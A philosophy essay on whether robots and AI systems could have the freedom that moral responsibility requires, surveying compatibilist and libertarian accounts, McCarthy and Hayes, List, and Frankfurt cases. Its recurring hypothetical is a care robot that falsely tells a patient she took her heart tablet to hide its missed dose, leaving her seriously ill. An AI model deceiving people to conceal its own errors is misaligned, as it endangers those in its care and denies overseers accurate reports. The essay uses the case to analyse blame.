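# Could a Machine Be Free Enough to Be Morally Responsible? Compatibilist and Categorical Accounts

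## The question and the terms it needs

Whether a machine could be morally responsible for what it does is a question for both the philosophy of free will and the ethics of technology. Philosophers usually call a being a moral agent if it can act rightly or wrongly and others can properly hold it responsible for doing so. Most also think responsibility requires some kind of freedom, but they have disagreed since antiquity about which kind. Some think an action can be free even if earlier events fully caused it. Others think responsibility requires a power that an agent could not exercise in such an action. Nearly all of this debate has been about humans, but it also bears on robots and AI systems, because people design them and their behaviour often follows strictly from a program and its inputs.

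Consider a care robot in a nursing home. One of its tasks is to bring a patient a heart tablet at noon and to record that she has taken it. One day it misses the dose. In the afternoon she asks whether she has had her tablet, and the robot tells her that she has, although the record in its memory shows otherwise. Its software had scored several possible replies, and the false one came out highest because it kept her calm and kept the missed dose hidden. So she does not ask the nurse for the tablet, and by evening she is seriously ill. The software is deterministic: with the same stored data and the same sensor readings it would produce the same sentence every time. (Whether "lie" is strictly the right word for that sentence depends on whether a robot can intend to deceive, which is part of the dispute.)

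The programmers who wrote the scoring rule, the company that sold the robot, the home that put it on the ward and the nurse who relied on it might all share the blame, but dividing blame among so many people is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any one person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that the problem grows as people lose the ability to control or intervene in what their machines do, leaving a "responsibility gap". But even if no human is to blame, the robot is blameworthy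 only if it is the right sort of thing to bear blame.

### Agents, patients and responsibility

An artefact is a thing someone made for a purpose, and the artefacts at issue here are mainly robots and AI systems. This definition does not rule out an artefact being an agent. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, the philosopher Himma defines an agent as anything that can perform acts. People and dogs are agents, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. He calls an agent artificial if other agents manufactured it from materials external to themselves. A moral agent is also accountable, which means that moral standards apply to what it does and others may judge it by them.

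A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something for its own sake. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes agents, which have responsibilities, from patients, which have rights. A being can be a patient without being an agent, as an infant is. The woman in the nursing home is a moral patient. The robot's moral status, meaning its standing as an agent, a patient or both, is still unsettled, and the question about blame concerns its standing as an agent.

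Being morally responsible for something takes more than causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it. The kind of moral responsibility that makes blame fitting usually requires three things: a causal link to the outcome, an ability to know and weigh the likely consequences, and the freedom to choose. The care robot meets the first condition, since it caused the patient to go without her tablet. It is arguable whether its stored record and its predictions of the patient's reactions amount to knowledge. Its freedom is even harder to assess, because people disagree about what freedom requires.

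Himma derives a similar pair of requirements from the idea of accountability. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong. For Himma, the second requires a minimal understanding of concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic principles such as the one against harming people without justification, and the ability to recognize the facts that make a principle relevant and to apply it correctly in plain cases. A robot running on a modern language model could give sound verdicts on most plain cases of deceiving a patient, but critics would reply that giving a verdict is not the same as understanding it.

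Himma says only that free choice requires, at minimum, that the agent be the direct cause of its behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man does not freely choose what he does next. The robot's own program produced the false sentence with nobody at the controls, but other people wrote that program. Other people also gave the nurse her genes and her upbringing. Himma's minimum leaves open whether either history matters.

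Himma also thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness, since praise and punishment make sense only as responses to a being that can feel things like pride and shame. But the philosopher Jen Semler argues, according to the summary in MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding can all exist without consciousness. That dispute is largely separate from the one about freedom. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) allows that a system could have either free will or conscious experience without the other.

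Engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy". An engineer calls a robot autonomous if it can perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without an operator. Philosophers more often mean self-government, and Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* uses the word, to a first approximation, for a psychological capacity of that sort. The care robot is autonomous in the engineer's sense, since no one steered it through the conversation, but this doesn't show that it governs itself. The choice of sense can determine whether a robot counts as a moral agent. For the philosopher John Sullins, a robot is a moral agent if no other agent directly controls it, it appears to act intentionally, and it holds a position with duties it seems to understand. He would therefore consider a robot a full moral agent if it could do a human nurse's job with an understanding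 of that role. If moral agency requires self-government, the robot's ability to work without an operator matters very little.

### Determinism and two conceptions of freedom

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future for the whole world. The robot's software is deterministic in a narrower sense. Its stored state and inputs fix its output, whether or not determinism is true of the world. Compatibilism is the view that freedom and responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. List points out that if compatibilism is correct, deterministic hardware does not by itself rule out free will, and he thinks this holds for machines as well as brains.

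Incompatibilists deny that freedom and determinism can go together. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people do have a freedom that determinism would rule out; the political view of the same name is unrelated. Free-will sceptics hold that no one has the freedom that deserved blame would require. By deserved, they mean what the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls basic desert, which is deserving blame or praise simply for what one did, apart from any good that the blame or praise would do. Pereboom defends a form of scepticism called hard incompatibilism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the reasoning. On this view, determinism would take away the control that basic desert needs. Most libertarian theories replace determinism with chance, which does not restore this control, and the one theory that might restore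 it in principle does not fit our best physics.

Much of this disagreement depends on two ways of understanding "could have done otherwise". An agent has a conditional ability to do otherwise if it would have acted differently had it chosen to, or had some other condition differed. For example, the care robot would have told the patient the truth if the scoring rule had given more weight to honesty. Categorical freedom, which is unrelated to Kant's categorical imperative, is the power either to act otherwise with the past and the laws exactly as they were or to be the ultimate source of one's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) pictures the power to act otherwise as a garden of paths that fork from a single past. An agent is an ultimate source only if something necessary for the action originates within the agent and not in earlier times and places. The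 care robot, as described, has neither form of categorical freedom. Compatibilists do not think responsibility requires it, and many now hold that responsibility requires no alternatives of either kind.

### The core argument and five answers

The question about machines then fits into a short argument with a blank in it, marked F:

1. A moral agent must have the capacity for moral responsibility.
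2. That capacity requires freedom of kind F.
3. Artefacts can have F. (Or: artefacts cannot have F.)
4. So artefacts can meet the freedom condition on moral agency. (Or: so artefacts cannot be moral agents.)

If artefacts cannot have F, they are not moral agents, however well they reason about ethics. But a robot that has F might still not be a moral agent, because it might lack knowledge of right and wrong, or consciousness, if Himma is right that moral agency requires it. List defines free will by three conditions: the system acts on something like beliefs and goals, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He thinks some AI systems may meet all three, but that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking.

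F must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. If responsibility requires self-government, showing that robots can work without an operator does not show that they meet that requirement.

Some philosophers reject the first step. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would count certain artificial agents as moral agents and have people correct or delete them when they behave badly, yet would not call them responsible. They compare these agents to dogs, which can save lives or damage property. On their view, too, the robot that lied to the patient is not to blame, so their proposal changes what counts as a moral agent but does not settle whether a machine could be morally responsible.

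Writers on machine agency have seldom said which F they mean. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed the debate and found that it does not engage with the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists. The participants mostly take human free will for granted and ask whether a machine could originate its actions as a person does. This makes their positions hard to classify, and some classifications below rest on what an argument assumes because its author does not state a view.

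Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thought that a computer could be morally responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as the computer HAL 9000 does in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Other philosophers exclude machines on grounds unrelated to determinism, which a compatibilist could also accept. Carissa Véliz calls machines "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but lack sentience. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that engineering and programming a robot undermines the autonomy of any capacities it has.

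Deborah Johnson comes closest to claiming categorical freedom for humans alone. Behdadi and Munthe quote her as writing that morality and accountability are coherent only because of a "mysterious, non-deterministic aspect" of moral agency, and they read this as a libertarian assumption. They add briefly that engineers might build that aspect into a machine. This remark is weak support for the view that artefacts could have categorical freedom, but the view is coherent, since the definition of categorical freedom does not require an agent to be biological or to have been born.

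| Position | What it implies for the care robot | Who holds it or comes near it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilist, and machines qualify | With the right capacities it could be to blame, deterministic software or not | Dennett; List, on freedom only |
| Compatibilist, but machines fail on other grounds | Determinism excuses nothing, but the robot lacks sentience, or autonomy, or something else it needs | Open to anyone who accepts the objections of Véliz or of Hakli and Mäkelä |
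| Categorical, and only humans qualify | Blame can fall only on the people around it | Johnson, as Behdadi and Munthe read her |
| Categorical, and machines could qualify | This robot is not to blame; one built differently might be | A possibility that Behdadi and Munthe mention |
| No one qualifies | Neither the robot nor its makers deserve blame in the basic sense | Pereboom |

### What philosophers believe about free will

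The best available figures on how philosophers divide over free will come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most from English-speaking countries and the rest people who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Of the 1,758 who answered the question on free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will (PhilPapers, *Free will*, 2020). The rest gave other answers, most often that they were undecided (4.6%).

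These percentages are not comparable with the main results of the first survey, in 2009, which covered only 99 departments and counted the answers differently. Bourget and Chalmers therefore drew a separate sample from similar departments. In that comparison, compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8% between the two surveys, while libertarianism fell from 13.8% to 12.8% and denial of free will from 12.2% to 10.0%. Libertarianism was much more common in the wider group than in these mostly doctorate-granting departments, so the size of the compatibilist majority depends somewhat on which philosophers are surveyed.

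Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, so the respondents may also differ from the rest. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. The results are especially hard to apply to the care robot because the question did not mention machines. A philosopher who chose compatibilism may think that a robot could one day be to blame for lying to a patient, or may agree with Véliz that nothing without sentience could ever be to blame.

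## What "could have done otherwise" means for a machine

After the patient falls ill, her family might ask the engineer who maintains the care robot whether it could have told her the truth. The engineer could fairly answer no, because the software is deterministic, or yes, because the speaker worked, the right record was in memory, and the robot may well have admitted missed doses to other patients. Philosophers have argued over answers like these in human cases for more than a century. Computer scientists have joined them since the 1960s, because a program that plans ahead needs to work out what it can do.

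### Conditional readings and their counterexamples

In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore pointed out that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, so "could" must distinguish between things that did not happen, and determinism does not erase that distinction. Moore suggested that a hidden condition explains it. He would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but he would not have run the two miles whatever he chose. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* (Wright, 2022) traces this approach back to David Hume and forward through A. J. Ayer, J. J. C. Smart and David Lewis.

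Moore's reading applies to the robot only if something in it counts as choosing. The natural candidate is the step where the software compares the scores and passes the winning reply to the speaker. If the true reply had won, the patient would have heard it, so on Moore's reading the robot could have told her the truth. A second robot might have a filter between the scoring step and the speaker that blocks every sentence admitting a missed dose. Even if the true reply won, the patient would hear nothing, so on the same reading this robot could not have told her the truth. Two equally deterministic machines can therefore differ in whether they could have done otherwise, on the conditional reading.

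C. A. Campbell, a Scottish libertarian, thought this missed what people care about when they blame someone. In a 1951 article he argued that "could have done otherwise" has to be categorical, with no "if" attached. He thought it was no use telling a man that he would have acted better if he had chosen to, unless he could also have chosen to. The robot could not have told the truth by that standard, because only one sentence could come out with everything exactly as it was. Campbell's standard doesn't allow us to suppose a different scoring rule.

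Other critics attacked the conditional as an account of what "could" means. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Taylor and Dennett, 2010) quotes in full J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Yet he may still be right that he could have. Suppose the care robot missed the noon dose because its gripper dropped the tablet, after picking up thousands of others without trouble. It tried and failed, but the nurses would still say that it could have picked that one up.

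Austin's golfer has an ability even though the conditional is false, but Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer pressed the reverse case, in which the conditional is true of someone who lacks the ability. Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. A robot could be in a similar position if its scoring rule penalized any reply that revealed its own mistakes so heavily that no patient's question could make such a reply score highest. The robot would still have given the honest reply if that reply had scored highest, so on Moore's reading it is able to tell the truth, which seems wrong. Adding that the robot would have chosen honesty if it had chosen to choose honesty only raises the same problem about the earlier choice.

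More recent compatibilists, among them Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, treat abilities as dispositions. A glass packed in foam would not break if someone dropped the box, but it is still fragile, because the foam only masks its fragility. Fara takes an ability to be roughly a disposition to do something when one tries, and bad luck or interference can likewise mask it on a given occasion. Vihvelin treats free will as a bundle of such dispositions, including the disposition to choose for reasons. This view handles Austin's golfer, who is good at short putts even on the day he misses, and Lehrer's example, since the man with the aversion has no working disposition to choose red sweets when he has reason to.

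The dispositional reading gives engineers something to test. They could run the robot through a thousand simulated conversations in which it has missed a dose, varying the patient's mood, her wording and the seriousness of the risk. A robot that told the truth in most of them would have an honest disposition that something masked that afternoon. The robot with the enormous penalty would lie in all of them and so lack the disposition. This explains the difference between the two robots much better than Moore's conditional does. But a critic like Campbell would object that knowing a robot is generally honest does not settle whether, in the state it was in at three o'clock, it could have been honest then. Wright reports that Chisholm, Lehrer, Randolph Clarke and List have all criticised conditional or dispositional readings for departing from what "could" ordinarily means.

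### Ability in a system of automata

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes came to the same problem from engineering. A program that decides by comparing the things it can do must treat several actions as open to it, even though it is a deterministic machine. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) therefore sets out to define "can" exactly. It models the world as a system of automata that send signals to one another. Each automaton's internal state and the signals it receives determine its next state.

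McCarthy and Hayes define what one automaton in a system can do by imagining that its output lines are cut and someone supplies the signals instead. The automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of those signals would eventually put the whole system into a state that meets the condition, whether or not the automaton would actually have sent that sequence.

Their worked example has three automata whose states are numbers, all starting at 0. At every step, automaton 2 adds to its state the number automaton 1 sends it, plus twice the number automaton 3 sends it. Automaton 1 sends a 2 on the first step and a 1 on every later step, while automaton 3 always sends 0. Automaton 2 therefore goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1. If we cut the line from automaton 1 and send automaton 2 a 1 on the first step instead, automaton 2 enters state 1. Automaton 1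 can therefore put automaton 2 in state 1, although it never will. Automaton 3 cannot, because if we cut its line instead, automaton 1 still sends a 2 on the first step, and no signal we send in place of automaton 3's can subtract from that, so automaton 2 still skips state 1. Whether an automaton can do something thus has a definite answer in this system, even though only one course of events will ever take place.

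If we cut the line between the care robot's software and its speaker, some sequence of signals sent to the speaker would make it say that the robot had missed the dose and that the patient should ring for the nurse. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition, this means the robot can tell her the truth. But a brick wired in where the software had been could also tell her the truth by that definition. McCarthy and Hayes admit it is counterintuitive that, once the system also takes signals from outside, what a thing can do depends on its place in the system and not on what it is like inside.

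Their remedy is to make the cut further in. If we cut a person's connection to the world at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we cut at the nerves leading to the muscles, the limits of his muscles apply, so he can no longer jump over the building, but he can still ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we imagine an "organ of will" that only sends decisions to the rest of the brain, and cut there, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he does not know it. The robot's abilities shrink similarly. With a cut at the speaker, it can recite next week's winning lottery numbers. With a cut just after the scoring step, it can give only one of the replies its software had proposed, which may or may not have included the truth.

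McCarthy and Hayes point out that if we narrow "can" far enough, an agent can do only what it actually does, and the word becomes useless. They think no single notion of "can" is best, because people use different ones for different purposes, which explains the engineer's two answers. For blame, the cut just after the scoring step looks the most relevant, because it leaves the robot's knowledge and skills in place and varies only which reply it picks. But the scoring rule, which made the robot lie, is on the other side of that cut, so an incompatibilist will say that the definition ignores the part of the machine that left it no alternative.

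Conclusions about who can do what also depend on where one automaton ends and another begins. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who looks at a room full of people and groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. They reply that each head interacts far more closely with its own body than with the other heads. A counting argument also suggests that few systems divide neatly into parts that exchange little information, so a system that divides neatly in one way is very unlikely to do so in another. The reply is plausible for people but less clearly right for robots, since a single program on a company's server might control every care robot in the country.

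### Choosing by comparing consequences

A brick in the robot's socket does not compare anything, and in later work McCarthy made comparison the heart of the matter. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a decision in two stages. The agent works out which actions are possible and what would follow from each, and then does the one whose result it prefers. For two actions *a1* and *a2* in a situation *s*, the rule is:

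*Choose(a1, a2, s)* = *a1* if the agent prefers *Result(a1, s)* to *Result(a2, s)*; otherwise *a2*.

*Result* gives the outcome of each action but doesn't determine which action will happen. The preference determines that. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can get two million dollars or one million, prefers to be richer, and so takes the two million. The whole process is deterministic, but it uses a list of alternatives to reach the choice. The care robot fits this pattern if its software predicted how the patient would react to each reply. Telling the truth would upset the patient and reveal the mistake, lying would leave the patient calm and the mistake hidden, and the robot's rule ranked the second result higher.

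McCarthy thought that the human sense of being free comes from observing the stage at which we have identified our choices but not yet decided between them. The AI researcher David McAllester made a similar point on the blog Computational Complexity (2005), writing that when he has not yet decided between two options, he seems to be in the same situation as a chess program that has not finished its calculation. The program's move is already certain, but the program still has to calculate it.

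On this account, chess programs have free will and most other software does not. As far as McCarthy could tell, a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly also lacks free will, because it reacts without comparing outcomes. A noughts-and-crosses program has free will if it chooses its moves by looking ahead, but not if it finds the same moves in a stored table, even though no opponent could tell the difference. So the thousand simulated conversations that would reveal a disposition to honesty would not show that a robot has free will in McCarthy's sense, because the robot could in principle pass them all by looking up its replies in a table.

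He suggested a test for apes in which success would make a learned table a less likely explanation. The ape pushes a prize off a shelf to one side or the other, and the prize bounces off six adjustable baffles towards the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. An ape that trained on 32 of them and then succeeded on the rest without further trial and error would probably be predicting the bounces. Engineers could similarly test the robot on unfamiliar conversations, but they could also read its code.

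McCarthy wrote that praise and blame need more structure than this, such as a notion of good and bad actions, and that he did not know whether all praise or blame of robots was artificial. By his definition, the care robot may have freely chosen to lie, but only in the sense that a chess program freely chooses to give up a pawn.

### Taylor and Dennett's chess programs

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett also use chess programs, but they ask what happens in nearby games instead of what happens inside the machine. They treat "Austin could have holed the putt" as a claim about possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. The sentence is true if Austin holes the putt in at least one world within some set, and the dispute is over which worlds belong in that set. If it includes worlds in which Austin has taken years of lessons, then even a hopeless golfer could have holed it. If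 it includes only worlds exactly like ours up to the moment of the putt, he misses in all of them, given determinism. Taylor and Dennett recommend a set of worlds very similar to ours but not identical to it, and they see no good reason to restrict it further. Austin himself wrote that "further experiments" might confirm his belief that he could have holed it, and such experiments would never repeat the exact conditions of the first putt.

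Suppose two chess programs play a series of games against each other on one computer. They use numbers that look random but come from a fixed formula, so the games vary, yet restarting the computer from cold would reproduce the same series move for move. In one game, program A loses because it does not castle, which would have sheltered its king behind a rook. If we replay the series exactly, A will never castle in that game. But if we start the number sequence at a different point, or vary the opening slightly, A may castle in many similar positions. Program B will not castle in any of them, because its programmer forgot to include the move. So even in a deterministic world, A could have castled and B could not. Anyone improving the programs would need to know this, because each needs a different repair.

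Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) concludes that the games show what a program is competent to do, and that this is a meaningful sense of what is possible for it. The same goes for the care robot. Replaying the afternoon exactly will always produce the lie, but replaying it with small changes (she asks ten minutes later, or sounds more worried) shows whether the robot was capable of honesty.

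Critics think Moore's conditional has returned in another form. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* reads Taylor and Dennett's "could have done otherwise" as "could have done otherwise if the past had been slightly different", which Campbell would have rejected. It adds that a chess computer connected to a source of quantum randomness, such as a Geiger counter, would not repeat its games after a restart. That is true, but it is hard to see how this would help program A, since a Geiger counter would give A other futures from exactly the same past without making it any better or worse at castling.

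Philosophical Disquisitions develops this point into a general argument. Suppose that two futures were possible from exactly the same conditions. Nothing in the agent's character or thinking could then explain which of them came about, because a difference there would be a difference in the conditions. So requiring that both futures be possible from exactly the same conditions seems to add nothing relevant to responsibility. Libertarians have replies that depend on their view of what an agent is. But the argument seems right against someone who would be satisfied with mere randomness in the robot's circuits.

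### List's three conditions

List requires more for free will than Taylor and Dennett do. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he objects that conditional readings weaken the notion of free will, and he thinks that having real alternatives is central to how people see themselves as responsible agents. He also accepts that the laws of physics may be deterministic. He reconciles the two by locating the alternatives at the level of beliefs, goals and choices rather than physics.

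List's method comes from Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining a system by treating it as something that acts on beliefs and desires. People take this stance towards one another all the time, and often towards a chess computer ("it wants my queen"). For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict well and extensively in this way is an intentional system. List is stricter and treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that the system really has beliefs and goals, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. For each of his three conditions for free will, he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that the system meets it.

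The first condition is intentional agency. A system has beliefs if it represents how things are, and desires if it represents or ranks how things should be. The care robot has a record that the patient did not take her tablet and a rule that ranks calm conversations above upsetting ones. Critics object that talk of a machine's beliefs is only shorthand for its algorithms. List answers that people can also be described at a lower level, in terms of neurons, and that nobody thinks this makes their beliefs unreal.

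List argues that intentional explanation also involves the second condition, alternative possibilities, because when we explain an action this way, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them in light of its goals and picked one on that basis. If the family asks why the robot lied *rather than* telling the truth, anyone who answers by citing its goals assumes that both options were open to it. Some philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, deny that freedom needs alternatives, and Dennett once used Martin Luther's "I can do no other" as an example of a free act without them. List thinks that Luther did have an alternative but could not take it without abandoning his values.

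List spells out the third condition, causal control by beliefs and goals, with two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose we think that the robot lied because it had the goal of hiding missed doses. Two things then have to be true:

1. Without that goal, the robot would not have lied.
2. With that goal, in other similar circumstances, it would also have lied.

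Both statements are plausible if the cause is the goal. If the makers had never given the robot that goal, it would have read out the record, and if she had asked an hour later or in different words, the goal would still have led to a lie. But the first statement is false if the cause is the exact pattern of electrical charges in the robot's memory, even though that pattern was how the robot physically stored the goal. If the pattern had been slightly different, say because the robot had stored one more temperature reading, it would still have lied. List concludes that in such cases the goal explains the action better than the physical details do.

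Taylor and Dennett apply a similar idea to causes. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains it, the state of the universe just after the Big Bang may have been enough to guarantee President Kennedy's assassination, but the assassination need not have depended on that exact state. To find out who was responsible, we look for things that made a difference, such as Lee Harvey Oswald pulling the trigger.

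### Many small states in one large state

To explain how a deterministic machine can have more than one possible course of action, List argues that what is possible depends on how finely we describe the present. A very simple robot, for example, might have only four complete physical states, or micro-states, and a program that gives each of them exactly one successor. We can also describe the robot more coarsely, by what it is doing as an agent, which gives three macro-states.

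| Micro-state | Next micro-state | Macro-state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Deciding what to tell the patient |
| 2 | 4 | Deciding what to tell the patient |
| 3 | 3 | Has told the truth |
| 4 | 4 | Has lied |

Anyone who knows the micro-state can predict the future with certainty, since 1 always leads to 3 and 2 to 4. But micro-states 1 and 2 are both ways of deciding what to tell the patient. If we hold fixed only that the robot is deciding, both the truth and the lie are possible. More exactly, if *f* gives the successor of each micro-state, a macro-state *N* is possible after a macro-state *M* whenever at least one micro-state *m* in *M* has *f(m)* in *N*. Here *f(1)* belongs to "has told the truth" and *f(2)* belongs to "has lied". The robot can therefore be deterministic at the micro level and indeterministic at the macro level without contradiction.

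However, the fork depends on how we group the states. If we put 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, each group leads only to itself and the fork disappears. Forks are also easy to create by grouping. If we describe a die in a shaken cup only as "in the cup", it can land on any of six faces, even if the laws of mechanics fix the result, and nobody thinks the die chooses. List says the point applies to any system we can describe at different levels. On his account, a fork counts towards free will when our best explanation of the system treats it as an agent choosing between options. The four-state model shows only that such an explanation is consistent with determinism at the lower level.

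An incompatibilist will say that the robot was in micro-state 2 that afternoon, from which it could only lie. To tell the truth, it would have had to be in micro-state 1, which would have required a different past. This is the worry behind the consequence argument, that nobody can change the past or the laws of nature, so nobody can change what follows from them. List replies that "could the robot have told her the truth?" is a question about an agent, and that micro-states have no place in the theory of agents. He compares the sceptic to someone who decides that unemployment doesn't exist because they can't find it in quantum mechanics. List thinks incompatibilists need to argue for their assumption that if only one sequence of events is physically possible, only one is possible for the agent.

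List's reply makes the idea of a higher-level fork coherent, as Wright agrees. But it does not give the robot categorical freedom, because List holds fixed only the part of the past that describes the robot as an agent. His robot could have told the truth in the sense that another robot with the same agent-level description would have. That may be the best sense available in a deterministic world, but it is closer to Taylor and Dennett's similar worlds than List's complaint about watering down suggests.

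The second condition is also in some tension with the third. Causal control requires the goal of hiding missed doses to lead reliably to a lie. If that goal is already part of the macro-state "deciding", then every micro-state in the group should lead to a lie, and there is no fork. The fork therefore has to come earlier, before the robot settles on hiding the mistake. But the care robot's makers fixed its scoring rule in advance, so it is not obvious that there was any such moment. List says that free choices can be predictable. His friends know that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant because he dislikes it, but he says the choice is still his. That seems right, but then "possible" means something more like "available to him" than "compatible with his state of mind", and it no longer fits the four-state model very well.

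### Chess computers, thermostats and the care robot

List would ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour *better* than any explanation that leaves choice out. This excludes chess computers and thermostats, which might otherwise seem to meet the conditions for free will. A chess computer considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, and a thermostat "believes" that the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating. But we can also describe a chess computer as a device that moves from one arrangement of the board to the next by a fixed rule, and List thinks this explains its behaviour equally well and may even be simpler. We have no such alternative for people. Nobody could explain in terms of particles why two taxi drivers, asked on different days for different stations, each took List to the right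 one.

This clearly disagrees with McCarthy, who treats chess programs as the standard example of simple free will. McCarthy looks at how a program reaches its move, while List looks at whether we need to mention choosing to explain the move. But if the chess computer's fixed rule can only be stated as "move to whichever position scores highest", the explanation may still rely on the language of choice, an awkward point for List's test that he partly concedes in a footnote.

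The test also makes the verdict on the care robot depend on its software. If an engineer could predict every reply from a scoring rule that fits on a page, the robot belongs with the thermostat. If it runs on a neural network so complicated that nobody can predict its replies except by asking what it is trying to achieve, List would allow that it may have free will. If researchers later found a simple mechanical explanation of the network, List could say that the robot had never been free, since he treats good explanation as evidence and not as a definition. This avoids the strange conclusion that the robot lost its free will because of their discovery. The answer is reasonable, but it makes any present verdict on a complex AI system provisional.

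### Is it the freedom that responsibility needs?

Wright raises a more basic doubt, about whether the forks List defends are enough for responsibility. List's evidence for forks is that economics, psychology and ordinary explanations of behaviour cannot do without them. But economists need the idea of a choice between options to explain what people buy, not to work out who deserves blame, so the kind of choice that explains purchases might fall short of the control that responsibility requires. Everyday psychology does connect choice with blame, but Wright argues that needing an idea to explain human behaviour does not show that it is enough to *justify* blaming anyone. Wright also argues that physical facts at the smallest scale can limit what is possible for an agent, in the ordinary sense of "possible", which would make it harder to keep the two levels apart.

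*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List by two philosophers of science, calls his conditions necessary but insufficient. The two philosophers think he has described only what they call functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without moment-to-moment human control. Strong free will, in their terms, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. They believe this takes conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because a being that feels nothing cannot care about its values. Moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and an ability to reflect on reasons. They place all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy and warn that calling such systems free would help developers to say "the system decided, not us".

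Some of these criticisms of List are mistaken. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* claims that he conflates free will with responsibility, but he says explicitly that free will alone is not enough for responsibility. It also claims that he rejects emergence, although he describes free will as an emergent phenomenon and defends the causal role of higher-level states. The danger that companies will blame their machines is real, but it does not show that the machines lack free will. A company can share the blame for what a free agent does, as an employer sometimes does for an employee.

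The point about revising goals is stronger. List's counterfactuals test whether the robot's goal made a difference to what it said, and the result is the same whether or not the robot could have questioned that goal. A nurse who lied to keep a patient calm could stop and ask whether calm was worth the risk to the patient's heart. If the care robot can't ask that, it could meet all three of List's conditions and still be unable to notice that it was following a bad rule. It is much less certain that asking such a question also requires feelings, and the main empirical support offered for that claim comes from studies of when ordinary people are willing to call a robot free.

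## Control by reasons as a test of freedom

Moore, Campbell and List disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means, but all three think an agent is responsible for an action only if it had some alternative. Harry Frankfurt called this assumption the principle of alternate possibilities and argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that it is false. The patient's family asked the engineer whether the robot could have told the truth, but if Frankfurt was right, how it came to lie matters much more.

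### An intervener who never intervenes

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is hardly to blame for the act. But if he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have moved him to act if he had decided differently.

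A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. So Frankfurt adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers to keep this hidden. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide on that action. Jones decides on it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet everything happened just as it would have without Black. Frankfurt notes that a suitably programmed machine could take Black's place.

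The care robot could contain such a machine. Suppose the company has installed a standby program that monitors the scoring step and changes the scores if the robot is about to select an honest reply. That afternoon the robot selects the lie without interference, and the program does nothing. If an engineer finds the program later, the discovery is damning for the company but has no bearing on whether the robot was to blame.

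The standby program differs from a filter that only blocks a robot's honest sentences before they reach its speaker. A robot with such a filter is closer to the man in John Locke's example, who wakes in a locked room and gladly stays because he likes the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out that this man could at least have decided to try the door, so he still has an alternative. Black leaves Jones unable even to decide otherwise.

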